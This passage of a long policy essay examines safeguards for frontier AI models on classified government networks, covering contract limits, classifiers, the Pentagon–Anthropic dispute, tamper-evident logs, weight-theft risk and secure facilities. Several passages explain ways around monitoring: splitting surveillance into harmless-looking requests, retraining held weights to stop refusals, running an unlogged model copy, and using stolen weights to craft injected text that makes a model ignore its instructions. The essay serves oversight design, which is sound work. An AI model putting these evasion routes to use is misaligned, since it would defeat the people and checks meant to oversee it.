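| Contract terms | Nothing to take effect; access to logs to discover a breach | Still binding, but the lab may never learn of a breach |
| Refusals learned in training | Nothing, because they are part of the weights; a new release to change them | Work, including the mistaken ones |
| Classifiers beside the model | A place in the path of every prompt and answer, regular updates, and somebody to read the alerts | Work, but age between deliveries, and the alerts stay inside |
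| Cleared lab staff | Badges, accounts, logs and permission for each compartment | Work on site, but staff cannot tell uncleared colleagues what they saw |

Contract terms can set limits that software cannot easily check, such as a ban that depends on why somebody wants the information. Anthropic's usage policy for defence work allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called this policy "a purely contractual limit", because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it.

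Refusals trained into a model work without an outside connection, but they are slow to correct. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. On an air-gapped network, the same fix might require new weights, so analysts could face mistaken refusals for weeks. A refusal also depends only on what the model can read, so a user may avoid one by leaving out the purpose of a request. An agency that holds the weights as an ordinary file can also retrain the model until it stops refusing.

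A classifier can record a suspicious request, alert someone or block the answer. Claude Gov had a limited monitor that recorded risk scores for prompts but could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores. This arrangement keeps the government's secrets from the lab, but the monitor helps the lab only if the department reads the scores and chooses to report a problem.

Lab employees with clearances can apply judgement that software lacks. However, the government decides who gets a clearance and which compartments they can access, and it can withdraw that access after they raise an awkward concern.

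### OpenAI's claim that it can verify its limits

OpenAI reached an agreement for classified work on 27 February 2026, the day the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines. Nobody may use its technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. The company's argument that it can enforce them is roughly this:

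1. The model runs only in the cloud, whereas a fully autonomous weapon would need it on an edge device, a computer in the field such as one aboard a drone.
2. OpenAI runs the safety stack, including classifiers that it can update, and does not supply models without safety training.
3. Cleared OpenAI engineers help the government, with cleared safety researchers "in the loop".
4. OpenAI can therefore "independently verify" that nobody crosses the red lines, and it can terminate the contract if the government breaks the terms.

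Cloud hosting only partly limits a model's use in weapons. A model in a distant data centre is poorly suited to steering a missile in its last seconds, because the connection is slow and an enemy can jam it. But the model could choose targets from drone images and send those targets to weapons that then fly themselves. Whether that counts as directing an autonomous weapon depends on the contract's wording, wherever the model runs. Cloud hosting doesn't prevent surveillance or automated decisions, since an agency would run both in a data centre anyway.

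The classifiers have a harder job, because mass surveillance consists of many requests that may each look harmless. A program could use the model to transcribe a call, extract the names, find each person's employer and rank the results. Intelligence analysts do all of these things lawfully. The work becomes mass surveillance when the program repeats it for 40,000 Americans, and a classifier that examines one request at a time cannot detect the repetition.

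A monitor that groups requests by user and dataset would do better, since it could show that one account had run the same search 40,000 times. Somebody would still have to check the agency's own records to find out whether the people searched for were Americans and what legal authority the user had.

False alarms are a problem even when a single request is enough to reveal a violation. Suppose one request in 100,000 breaks the rules, and a classifier flags 95 per cent of those and 1 per cent of legitimate requests. In a million requests, it would flag nine or ten violations and about 10,000 legitimate requests. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take more than 800 hours.

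Those reviewers also need permission to read the alerts. An alert that quotes a secret prompt is itself secret, and it may belong to a compartment that OpenAI's staff cannot access. If agency employees review it instead, the check is no longer independent. The agency could give the lab a monthly count of alerts, but the lab could not tell from it whether any alert was a violation.

Cleared staff could investigate some alerts, though being "in the loop" could mean anything from approving each new use to being available for advice. An engineer who found a violation could report it inside the government but could not describe it to OpenAI's uncleared executives. The executives would have to decide whether to end the contract knowing little more than that the engineer was worried.

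The contract allows "all lawful purposes", essentially the term that Anthropic refused. Its ban on independently directing autonomous weapons applies only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, so a change of policy might narrow the ban. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to the laws and policies as they exist today. That interpretation is plausible but not certain, because the contract language OpenAI published gives the date of one Pentagon directive, in a sentence about testing, but no date for the rules that require human control.

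The surveillance terms are stronger. On 2 March OpenAI announced an additional ban on deliberately tracking Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial sellers. Agencies can often buy data that they would otherwise need a warrant to collect. OpenAI also said that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use its services. But the ban covers only intentional surveillance, and intent is hard to establish from a log of requests.

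OpenAI's arrangement could catch careless users and make large-scale misuse harder to hide, which a contract alone cannot do. But the phrase "independently verify" is too strong, because the customer controls the network, the clearances and most of the facts needed to interpret an alert. The terms may also have changed since then, because OpenAI was among the eight companies in the May 2026 agreements.

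### How the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The department asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave different reasons for each ban. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, Anthropic believed that AI enabled things that "existing law was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

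In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors "would never hold any veto power over" the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

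Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. The designation lets the department exclude a supplier and bar contractors from using that supplier's products in their defence work. The department relied on two laws, which led to two court cases.

Michael has since described Anthropic's terms as broader. On CNBC in November he said they ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The California court treated it as undisputed that Anthropic had ultimately held out over only two uses. Michael may have been describing terms Anthropic offered to drop during negotiations.

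### Two rulings that point in opposite directions

| | California district court, 27 August 2026 | Appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit), 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on defence procurement | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) |
| Who poses the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person may do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Much the same list, plus extracting data, ending in "otherwise manipulate" |
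| Is a bad motive necessary? | Yes | No |
| Why the department acted | To punish Anthropic for its public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Advance notice | The department denied Anthropic the notice it was due | A chance to respond afterwards was enough |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld, 2 to 1 |

The difference between the laws explains part of the conflict. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions under the narrower definition, but held that FASCSA "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." The courts also disagreed about why the department acted, a question that does not depend on either definition.

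The California court found the government's own conduct inconsistent with a genuine fear of sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to compel Anthropic's services as essential shortly before he called the company a danger, and the department kept negotiating with it afterwards. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the appeals court noted that the department had done business with Anthropic through years of the company's public advocacy on AI safety and acted only when the negotiations failed.

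For closed networks, the most important part of the appeals ruling concerns updates. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the government had already dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate an installed model. The majority instead reasoned that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber" and that Anthropic shapes each new version through training.

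An agency that needs new versions of any commercial model depends on whoever trains them, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI. National Law Review warns that the same reasoning could cover any supplier that can push software updates or cut off a customer who does not pay. It would seem to apply more clearly to OpenAI's right to run and update classifiers than to Claude Gov's monitor, which could not affect the model. The department accepted OpenAI's controls anyway, which suggests that it objected less to technical control than to a supplier forbidding uses that the law allows.

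Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate", like the other verbs in the law, should cover only subversive or deceptive acts and not a contractor's honest enforcement of its terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Full courts seldom grant such requests, but Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thinks this one is likely to succeed because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had apparently not decided by early December. The FASCSA designation remains in force in the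 meantime. It covers defence work but does not bar Anthropic from working with the rest of the government, according to myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

### Should a supplier be able to refuse lawful uses?

The government's case begins with democratic authority. Voters elect the president and Congress, who set the law and are accountable for wars, but they don't elect Amodei or Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. If each supplier could add its own rules, what a military unit was allowed to do might depend on whose model it had installed.

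A commander also needs to know that a tool will work in a crisis. The appeals court gave this great weight in April, when it declined to suspend the designation during the war with Iran. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court balanced a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the department obtains vital AI in wartime.

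Anthropic's defenders can reply that a limit agreed in advance is not a veto, because the department can read the terms and buy something else. The California court agreed that the department was free to choose its vendor and objected only to the broader punishment. The department answers that switching takes time. It needed about seven months to move its work away from Claude, so a single supplier's refusal could have mattered a great deal for much of a war. That delay is a good reason to keep a second model ready, but a weaker reason to forbid suppliers from setting any terms.

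Amodei's two reasons also deserve different treatment. His claim that Claude is too unreliable for autonomous weapons is like an aircraft maker's limit on how much a plane can carry. The maker knows the product best, but the limit should change if tests show the plane can carry more. His objection to surveillance would remain even if Claude worked perfectly. A company may decline to sell for that purpose, but it has no special expertise in how much surveillance a democracy should allow.

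The critics' best argument is that "lawful" is a weak limit on new and secret activities. Much surveillance law was written when the government could collect more data than its employees could read. A model that can read all of it removes that practical limit without breaking any rule. If the use is also secret, the people under surveillance cannot challenge it in court, journalists cannot easily report it, and the department's own lawyers largely decide what is lawful.

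The government can rightly answer that Congress should write the rules. A statute is better than a private contract, since the next supplier may not ask for the same terms, but Congress may take years to update the law. The government can also answer that classified programmes already have overseers with clearances, but how well they can check use depends on their access and independence.

A group of 17 former national security officials, including former director of national intelligence Avril Haines, told the appeals court that no company can promise safe development "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The department accepted safeguards in OpenAI's contract, which is some evidence against the strongest version of this claim. However, OpenAI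 also promised to allow all lawful purposes. A lab that wanted to prohibit a lawful use would now have good reason to fear such a designation.

Under a workable compromise, the lab would state its limits before the sale and could refuse to deliver the next version if the agency broke them, but it could not switch off or alter the installed version. With at least seven months' notice, the agency would have time to move to another model. This would let the lab penalize a breach without interrupting an operation, but it works only if somebody can establish that a breach has happened.

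### Inspectors, committees and outside evaluators

An inspector general investigates waste, abuse and lawbreaking inside an agency, and reports to both its head and Congress. The Pentagon's inspector general already has investigators with security clearances and a legal right to the department's records, so it is the most natural office to examine a model's logs. But the law allows the defense secretary to stop certain investigations on national security grounds if he tells Congress, and presidents can dismiss inspectors general. Trump dismissed the Pentagon's in January 2025, along with more than a dozen others.

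Congressional committees are more independent of the department and control its budget. Members of the armed services and intelligence committees can receive secret briefings, and a committee could require the department to report every new category of use. But a committee will not know to ask for the logs of a program it has never heard of, such as one that ranks phone records.

Contractors could tell Congress about such programs, but the White House has made this harder. In November 2026 Trump directed federal contractors to notify the White House of congressional requests for information about their government work and to work with it on those requests, according to a news item published alongside Defense Daily's *Project Meridian Activities ‘Have Been Entirely Opaque,’ Judge Says*. A lab that wanted to warn a committee about misuse by the administration would first have to involve the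 administration. Some of the safeguards may also be secret. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that the administration was agreeing secret safety measures with the companies, while lawmakers criticised its "ad-hoc" AI strategy.

Cleared outside evaluators could test whether the controls work, which neither an inspector general nor a committee is well equipped to do. They could secretly insert 100 imitation violations into ordinary traffic and count how many lead to an investigation. If 60 do, the true detection rate is probably between 50 and 70 per cent. The result would be much better evidence of whether OpenAI's arrangement works than a description of its parts. The evaluators would still need the government's permission to enter, so a contract should give them a fixed term and require written reasons for removing them.

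### Logs that neither side can alter

All these overseers need a trustworthy record of what people asked the model to do. The agency could delete an embarrassing entry, and a lab that ran the logging software could invent one. A hash chain makes either change detectable. For each new record *r*ₙ, the software computes

*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁ ‖ *r*ₙ)

where H is a hash function, *h*ₙ₋₁ is the hash from the step before, and ‖ means joining the two end to end. Changing record 500 changes its hash and every later one.

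Whoever runs the machine could still recompute the whole chain after changing a record. To detect this, the agency, the lab and the inspector general could each write down the latest hash every evening. If the agency later altered an entry from Tuesday, the recomputed chain would no longer match the hash recorded that night.

The lab's cleared staff should keep its copy in a safe on the site. A typical hash is the same length as an encryption key, so if the lab took a hash off the site each night, a compromised machine could send out a key instead.

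A hash chain also cannot reveal requests that never reached the log, such as those sent to a second copy of the model that an agency runs without the logging software. The site can make this harder by releasing the key that decrypts the weights only to hardware whose attestation shows it is running the approved logger and classifiers. An agency willing to open the server could still get around this check.

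The complete log would be among the most sensitive files on the network, since it would show what every analyst was trying to find out. It should be encrypted, with the key split between the agency and the inspector general. A judge or committee could hold a spare copy of the agency's half in case the agency refused to cooperate. The lab does not need to read the log as long as someone it trusts can answer narrow questions about it, such as how many searches covered Americans and under what legal authority.

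## What is gained when the same model also runs elsewhere

Logs, transfer limits and sealed hardware protect the copy of a model at one site. A lab usually runs its models in commercial data centres too, which gives critics an argument that the secure site does little against theft:

1. A thief needs only one copy of the weights, because every copy works equally well.
2. The weights at the government site also sit in commercial data centres.
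3. Those data centres are easier to break into.
4. So even a perfect government site does not stop thieves from getting the model.

Labs have spread their models more widely as their business has grown. In 2023 OpenAI said it shared the weights of its proprietary models only with Microsoft, VentureBeat reports. Anthropic now rents computing from at least six companies. Thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* names Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Nscale and Lambda, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* adds SpaceXAI. Accounts of these contracts do not identify which buildings hold which models, but running a model in a building requires putting its weights there.

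The claim that commercial sites are easier to steal from is also plausible, since the leading labs seem to be at or below SL3. RAND (2024) estimated that the most capable states had more than an 80 per cent chance of finding and exploiting a flaw in the software that runs a model, while an amateur had less than a 20 per cent chance.

### The arithmetic of many copies

Suppose *n* sites hold the same weights, and site *i* has a chance *p*ᵢ of losing them in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one theft is

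1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

Nobody knows the real chances, so the figures in this table are assumptions.

| Sites that hold the weights | Chance of at least one theft in a year |
|---|---|
| Five sites at 2% each | 9.6% |
| Ten sites at 2% each | 18.3% |
| Commercial copy at 20%, no government copy | 20% |
| Commercial copy at 20%, government site at 2% | 21.6% |
| Commercial copy at 20%, government site at 20% | 36% |
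| Commercial copy at 10%, government site at 2% | 11.8% |

Adding a government site with a 2 per cent risk of theft to a commercial copy with a 20 per cent risk raises the total risk to 21.6 per cent. Eliminating the risk at the government site would lower that total by only 1.6 percentage points, while halving the risk to the commercial copy would lower it by 9.8. A lab that cares only about theft should therefore spend its next dollar on protecting the commercial copy, unless protection there costs several times as much.

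But the government site still needs good security. If the agency's copy were as exposed as the commercial one, the total would be 36 per cent, so good security at the agency removes 14.4 points. The argument against extra security at the government site applies only to the last few measures.

Real sites share software, staff and suppliers, so their risks are not independent. If one flaw in the serving code exposed all ten of the sites with a 2 per cent risk, and there were no other way in, the chance of a theft would be 2 per cent instead of 18.3 per cent. This overlap further weakens the case for perfecting the government site. If every method that works there also works on the commercial copy, the total chance of theft is the commercial copy's 20 per cent, however well the agency guards its own copy.

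Sharing also makes the 2 per cent figure harder to believe. Anyone can rent the commercial product, so a thief can practise on it before trying the government site. An engineer who maintains both copies can compromise both. Anthropic warned in its filing for a stock market listing that spies might get jobs at the company under false identities and that outsiders might pressure its employees, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

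Even rival labs share suppliers. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, both rely on Slack, an internal messaging service. According to thezvi's *AI #192*, friendly hackers got into Anthropic's Slack in October 2026 through flaws in other companies' products. Engineers may well discuss on Slack how they protect model weights, including at sites with no connection to it, even though nobody should keep the weights themselves there.

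A state that wants to steal the weights will presumably try the easiest copy, which for now is probably a commercial one. If the lab hardened its commercial sites, the state might target the government's copy instead, and security measures there that had looked wasteful would start to matter.

### What the secure site protects in any case

The most important reply is that the government built the site mainly to protect its own use of the model, not the lab's property. A theft from a commercial data centre in Virginia does not reveal what an analyst asked on a secret network. A saboteur who alters the commercial copy does not change the one that the agency has already installed and checked. The agency's model also keeps running if the internet fails.

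The separation is incomplete, however, because a thief with the same weights can experiment unobserved for months to find text that makes the model ignore its instructions. The thief can then plant that text in a document that an analyst is likely to give to the government's copy. This is another reason to limit what the model can do after it reads outside material.

A second reply is that the government's version may be unique, as Claude Gov might be. How much this matters depends on what makes it different. If the agency trained its version on secret reports, nobody can steal those reports from the commercial copy. But if the lab only trained the government version to refuse less often, a thief can do the same to stolen commercial weights and would lose little by ignoring the government site.

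A lab could also apply what it learns at the government site to its other sites later. RAND designed its secure inference data centres around one-way data devices and small components whose correctness engineers can prove mathematically. It says existing technology is good enough to build these centres and recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, but concedes that limited connections, fixed software and restricted access make the design unsuitable for most other uses. A lab could use the one-way devices and proven components in its commercial sites, but probably not the whole design. This is the weakest of the three replies because the benefit depends on what the lab later chooses to do, and it doesn't protect copies already in use.

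### Models that labs keep off the open market

The many-copies argument fails if there are no commercial copies. A lab that restricts its strongest model to a few users could, in principle, keep every copy on strict networks. If the risk at each of two sites is 2 per cent, the combined risk is 4 per cent, about a fifth of the risk to the commercial copy in the example. The lab would also have to protect the copies at its training and research centres, which exist whether or not it sells the model.

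The best-documented case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from general sale because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In April 2026 the company offered it to nearly 50 partners in Project Glasswing, a programme to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers could exploit them. The partners could use the model through Anthropic's own online service and the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, without visiting a secure facility.

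AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) gives the most specific public location for the model, Amazon's ordinary commercial region in northern Virginia. Only organisations on an approved list can use it there. Google offered the model to selected customers as a private preview, according to Gerstenhaber's *Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). Microsoft also listed the model, but the listing does not establish whose machines run it. Anthropic thus restricted who could use Mythos Preview much more than where it ran. Its partners may have applied extra safeguards to the weights that they have not described.

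A handful of people in a private online forum gained unauthorized access to Anthropic's Mythos model on the day it was announced, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Fortune (2026), also citing Bloomberg, reports that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group used leaked information about Anthropic's past practices to guess the model's online address. They reportedly used the model without stealing its weights, so Anthropic could still cut them off. On an air-gapped network, they would also have needed a way into the building.

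In June Anthropic invited another 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to its Claude Mythos preview, provided they met its security requirements (Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* mentions power, water and telephone companies). It would be hard to serve them all from a network with a strict cap on outgoing data. Anthropic had set aside $100 million in credits and charged $125 per million output tokens, so half of the credits would buy 400 billion output tokens. A cap of 2 kilobytes per second passes about 16 billion tokens a year, so delivery would take 25 years, or two and a half if 90 per cent of the output were reasoning that stayed inside the network. A network this strict therefore suits a restricted model only if the lab also limits the model's output.

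On 9 June Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general sale and restricted Claude Mythos 5 to a small group. AWS (2026) describes Mythos 5 as "the same model without those safety classifiers". If the classifiers are separate programs, as they usually are, a thief who copied the weights of Fable 5 would have Mythos 5 too. In that case, strict security for Mythos 5 alone would have protected its users' prompts but done little to protect the model. Judging whether a restricted model can benefit from strict weight security therefore requires checking whether any product on general sale uses the same weights.

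### Three policies

A lab, or a government that sets rules for labs, could secure only the government copy, secure every copy of a model above a certain capability level, or keep each new model in secure facilities for a while before releasing it. The theft figures below use the earlier assumptions, and for the third policy they spread the commercial risk evenly over the year.

| Policy | Chance of theft in the model's first year | Revenue | Research speed | Outside testing |
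|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure only the government copy | 21.6% | Almost no loss | Almost no loss | Continues as now |
| Secure all copies above a capability threshold | 4% with two sites, 9.6% with five | Loses most public sales of that model | Slower, because researchers must work inside | Only by people admitted to the sites |
| Secure for six months, then release | 12.3% | Loses the months when the model is newest | Slower until release | The public's tests start six months late |

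Securing only the government copy is the easiest policy to adopt, because it leaves the lab's commercial business alone. A lab can improve on it by also securing the commercial copies to a moderate level. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls and estimates that a lab could introduce them within six to twelve months. If these controls halved the risk to the commercial copy, they would reduce the overall risk six times as much as making the government site perfectly secure. The reduction would be smaller against the most capable states.

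Securing every copy reduces risk the most but also has the largest commercial cost. More than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. The lab would keep some of that revenue, since some customers would buy an older model, but many would go to a competitor with a newer one. Anthropic also told investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to less careful rivals, and moving all research on a model into an enclave would burden it far more than its present measures do.

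The capability threshold is also difficult to apply. The lab has to decide before training ends, because the unfinished weights are already worth stealing. If it waits for the finished model's test results, the weights will have spent months in an ordinary data centre.

Outside testing would also be weaker, because a few invited experts would miss most of the rare faults that public use exposes. The policy therefore best suits a model that would do grave harm if stolen and that the lab does not plan to sell widely.

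Holding a model back for three months cuts the first-year risk from 21.6 to 17.1 per cent, and holding it back for six cuts it to 12.3. The delay also makes a later theft less valuable, because other developers catch up. The best Chinese models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Yeni Şafak cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that models with public weights trail closed ones by about four months.

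The same figures show why a lab would resist a long hold. After six months, a thief would gain little from the weights because he could download a similar model, but paying customers could download one too. A hold of two or three months would keep some of the security benefit and most of the sales. If every leading lab waited equally long, none would lose customers to an American rival, though Chinese developers would have more time to catch up.

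This policy would also reverse the present order of testing, because analysts would encounter a new model's faults before the public did, while secret work depended on its answers. The agency could use the first months for trials and for repairing its own software, roughly as Project Glasswing's partners did with Mythos Preview. Important work could stay with the older model during that time.

For an ordinary commercial model, the best combination seems to be securing the government copy well and raising all other copies to SL3. I would reserve the stricter policies for models whose theft would itself be dangerous, and I would prefer a short hold across the industry to a long one at a single lab.

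### Methods that staff carry in their heads

Even if every copy of the weights were perfectly protected, a rival could still catch up by learning the lab's methods or imitating its model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the methods algorithmic insights, meaning new techniques and know-how that materially improve AI systems. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing needed for a given level of language performance about every eight months. At that rate, the computing needed falls nearly threefold in a year, so a rival who learned a year's worth of insights could do with 10,000 chips what would otherwise take almost 30,000.

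A lab can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but researchers have to know the methods they use. Some of the most valuable methods can be described briefly. Experts at a workshop for the study said that the central idea of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. Even with outgoing data capped at 2 kilobytes per second, a one-page description could be sent in less than two seconds.

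A thief can use stolen weights immediately, but they give him only one model, while a stolen method can improve every model he trains afterwards if he has the chips, data and engineers to use it. DeepSeek's chief executive told investors that he needed 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model and could get 16,000, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. A method that cut the number of chips required to a third would still leave him about 50,000 short.

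The main defence is to divide the methods into compartments, so that no single employee knows enough to rebuild the whole system. At the highest level, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would bar anyone from working in more than one of the top compartments, restrict researchers' travel and possibly house them on site. The experts disagreed about whether such measures are worth the damage to research, which often advances by combining ideas from several teams. A government site that only runs finished models can avoid most of this problem. The lab can keep its training methods out of the delivery and send engineers who know the serving code but not those methods. Strict weight security also helps a little, because an expert can work out some of the methods from the weights.

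### Imitating a model from its answers

Training an imitation on a model's answers is called distillation. Labs can block suspicious accounts, but Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign developers also buy records of conversations that other people had through legitimate accounts. The lab sees only ordinary use in these cases, so it has no reason to intervene.

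In July 2026 senior American officials called distillation "stealing" after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a strong model with public weights. Transformer points out that nobody outside the company knows how much of K3's ability came from American models rather than its developers' own work. If most of that ability came from distillation, guarding the weights of a model that is also sold to the public preserves less of a lab's lead than the theft figures suggest.

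If a model is also sold to the public, a rival can buy the answers needed to imitate it without access to the secret network. The network does limit imitation of a model that runs nowhere else, because that model's answers are classified and its users cannot legally sell them.

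## Who would build, staff and pay for such facilities

A lab or government that decides to secure a model at an SL5 site needs a special building, special chips and vetted staff, which can take years to obtain. Somebody therefore has to start preparing and paying for the site well before it is clear that anyone will need it.

### Lead times

The SL5 Task Force wants a switch to SL5 to be possible by 2028 or 2029 and allows six months for it. That time covers only the move into a finished site. The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the task force, says the switch would take three to six months.

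Chips are probably the slowest part, because a buyer who asks for security features after the design has gone to the factory has to wait for the next generation. Thiergart and colleagues therefore urge labs to approach manufacturers while a chip's architecture is still being planned.

Suppose, for illustration, that suitable chips take three years from first request to delivery, a shielded building takes two, and a vetted team takes one. A lab that started on all three in January 2027 would have everything in January 2030, just after the task force's target. Finishing the building faster would not help, because the chips would still arrive last. The lab could start operating sooner with the protected chips now on sale, but they would leave it exposed to anyone able to open a server.

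Switching quickly also requires somebody to pay for a suitable building before anyone is certain to use it for SL5. The owner could run ordinary work there in the meantime, but would then have to inspect or replace any machine that unvetted people had handled.

The SL5 Task Force plans to build a prototype SL5 data centre with frontier labs "this year", according to *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, an undated recruitment page from the research training programme MATS. Recruits would physically test the components. The task force expects labs to need the technology within one or two years, sooner than new chips would arrive in the example.

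### Nevo's national sprint

Sella Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes a government programme to develop the missing technology and build the sites. Nevo is a RAND researcher who helped devise the five security levels. The White House's National Security Council and its science office would coordinate the work, which has three stages for facilities:

1. The Defense Department, the Energy Department and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation study feasibility. They check whether existing sites are suitable for conversion, what a new one would require, and who has the legal authority to run it.
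2. The Defense or Energy Department builds small prototypes that run finished models but do not train them from scratch. These test the technology, train staff and serve government users.
3. One of the two departments leads construction of full-scale sites with labs, chip manufacturers and cloud companies.

The prototypes in the second stage would closely resemble the enclaves that a secret network needs. Nevo also wants them to serve as "emergency" facilities for a model found after training to be too important to leave in an ordinary data centre.

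The programme also makes requests of many other agencies.

| Agency | Main request |
|---|---|
| NSA and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency | Give labs better methods for finding flaws in their software |
| DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency | Develop tools that replace insecure code, and mathematical proofs of security that non-specialists can use |
| DARPA and the National Science Foundation | Fund protected AI hardware beyond the first laboratory experiments |
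| Commerce Department | Trace AI components from the factory to the data centre, including shipping routes |
| CISA and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency | Design vetting for lab staff |
| NSA, Cyber Command and CIA | Attack important AI systems every quarter as a test, with methods that commercial testers cannot use |
| Intelligence agencies generally | Warn labs of threats, and give key employees clearances faster |

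Nevo thinks each of these would be worth doing even without the wider programme. The quarterly attacks would be particularly valuable because the strongest argument against SL5 is that nobody has publicly tested it against a state. They would also give the testing agencies detailed knowledge of how to break into a lab, so the lab might want a contract limiting what they can do with it.

Nevo writes that full-scale construction would require "tens of billions in funding" but gives no breakdown. Much of that would presumably pay for the chips, power and cooling that any large data centre needs. If a secure site costs $30 billion, and that is a fifth more than the same site would cost without the added security, then security accounts for $5 billion. The government would have to decide whether to pay only for the security or for the whole site.

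### Why a lab would spend too little

Theft or sabotage would harm many people besides the lab, so the lab has too little reason to prevent it. Nevo gives the example of a foreign state that plants a backdoor for use in wartime. The backdoor could be disastrous for the country but does not reduce the lab's profits in peacetime.

Suppose a theft would cost the lab $20 billion and everyone else $80 billion, and a secure site would reduce the chance of theft by ten percentage points a year. The site would be worth $2 billion a year to the lab and $10 billion a year to the country as a whole. If it costs $5 billion a year to run, the lab will not build it alone, but a subsidy of a little over $3 billion a year would make it worthwhile for the lab.

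Competition makes this worse, because a lab that spends heavily on security can fall behind one that does not. Nevo cites the labs' published commitments as evidence. Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that would substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI committed to no specific security measures for comparable models. Both policies date from 2025 and may understate what the companies do in practice.

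Gekker and colleagues consulted experts, who ranked public-private partnerships sixth in importance among ways to improve AI security. These partnerships would fund measures that no single organisation could achieve. Several of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security services and could profit from such partnerships. The paper discloses this. The ranking came from the experts, although Irregular's researchers helped to design the interviews.

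### Five sensitivity levels for staff

Thiergart and colleagues assign every job one of five sensitivity levels based on what it gives access to. Everyone completes a "Private SF-86", a questionnaire modelled on the government's form for security clearances. The obligations become stricter at each level.

| Level | Checks and obligations |
|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Standard confidentiality agreement, periodic criminal checks and account audits |
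| SenL-3 | Must report foreign contacts; restrictions on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the employee and with references; must report travel and accept two-person authorization |
| SenL-5 | Intensive monitoring, special rules for custodians of the weights, and restrictions after leaving the job |

The company repeats the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest, so the levels differ much more in how deeply it investigates people than in how often. Someone whose vetting is unfinished can start work only with extra precautions.

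In a Red Zone, a custodian must escort even a SenL-4 engineer who maintains important software, as well as a technician who visits twice a year to service the cooling. The custodian has to stay with them and log what they do, so every repair also takes up a custodian's time.

### What two-person rules require

Keeping two custodians in a server room around the clock takes 336 hours of work a week. If each custodian averages 34 hours a week after holidays and training, the room needs about ten, with nobody to spare for escorting visitors.

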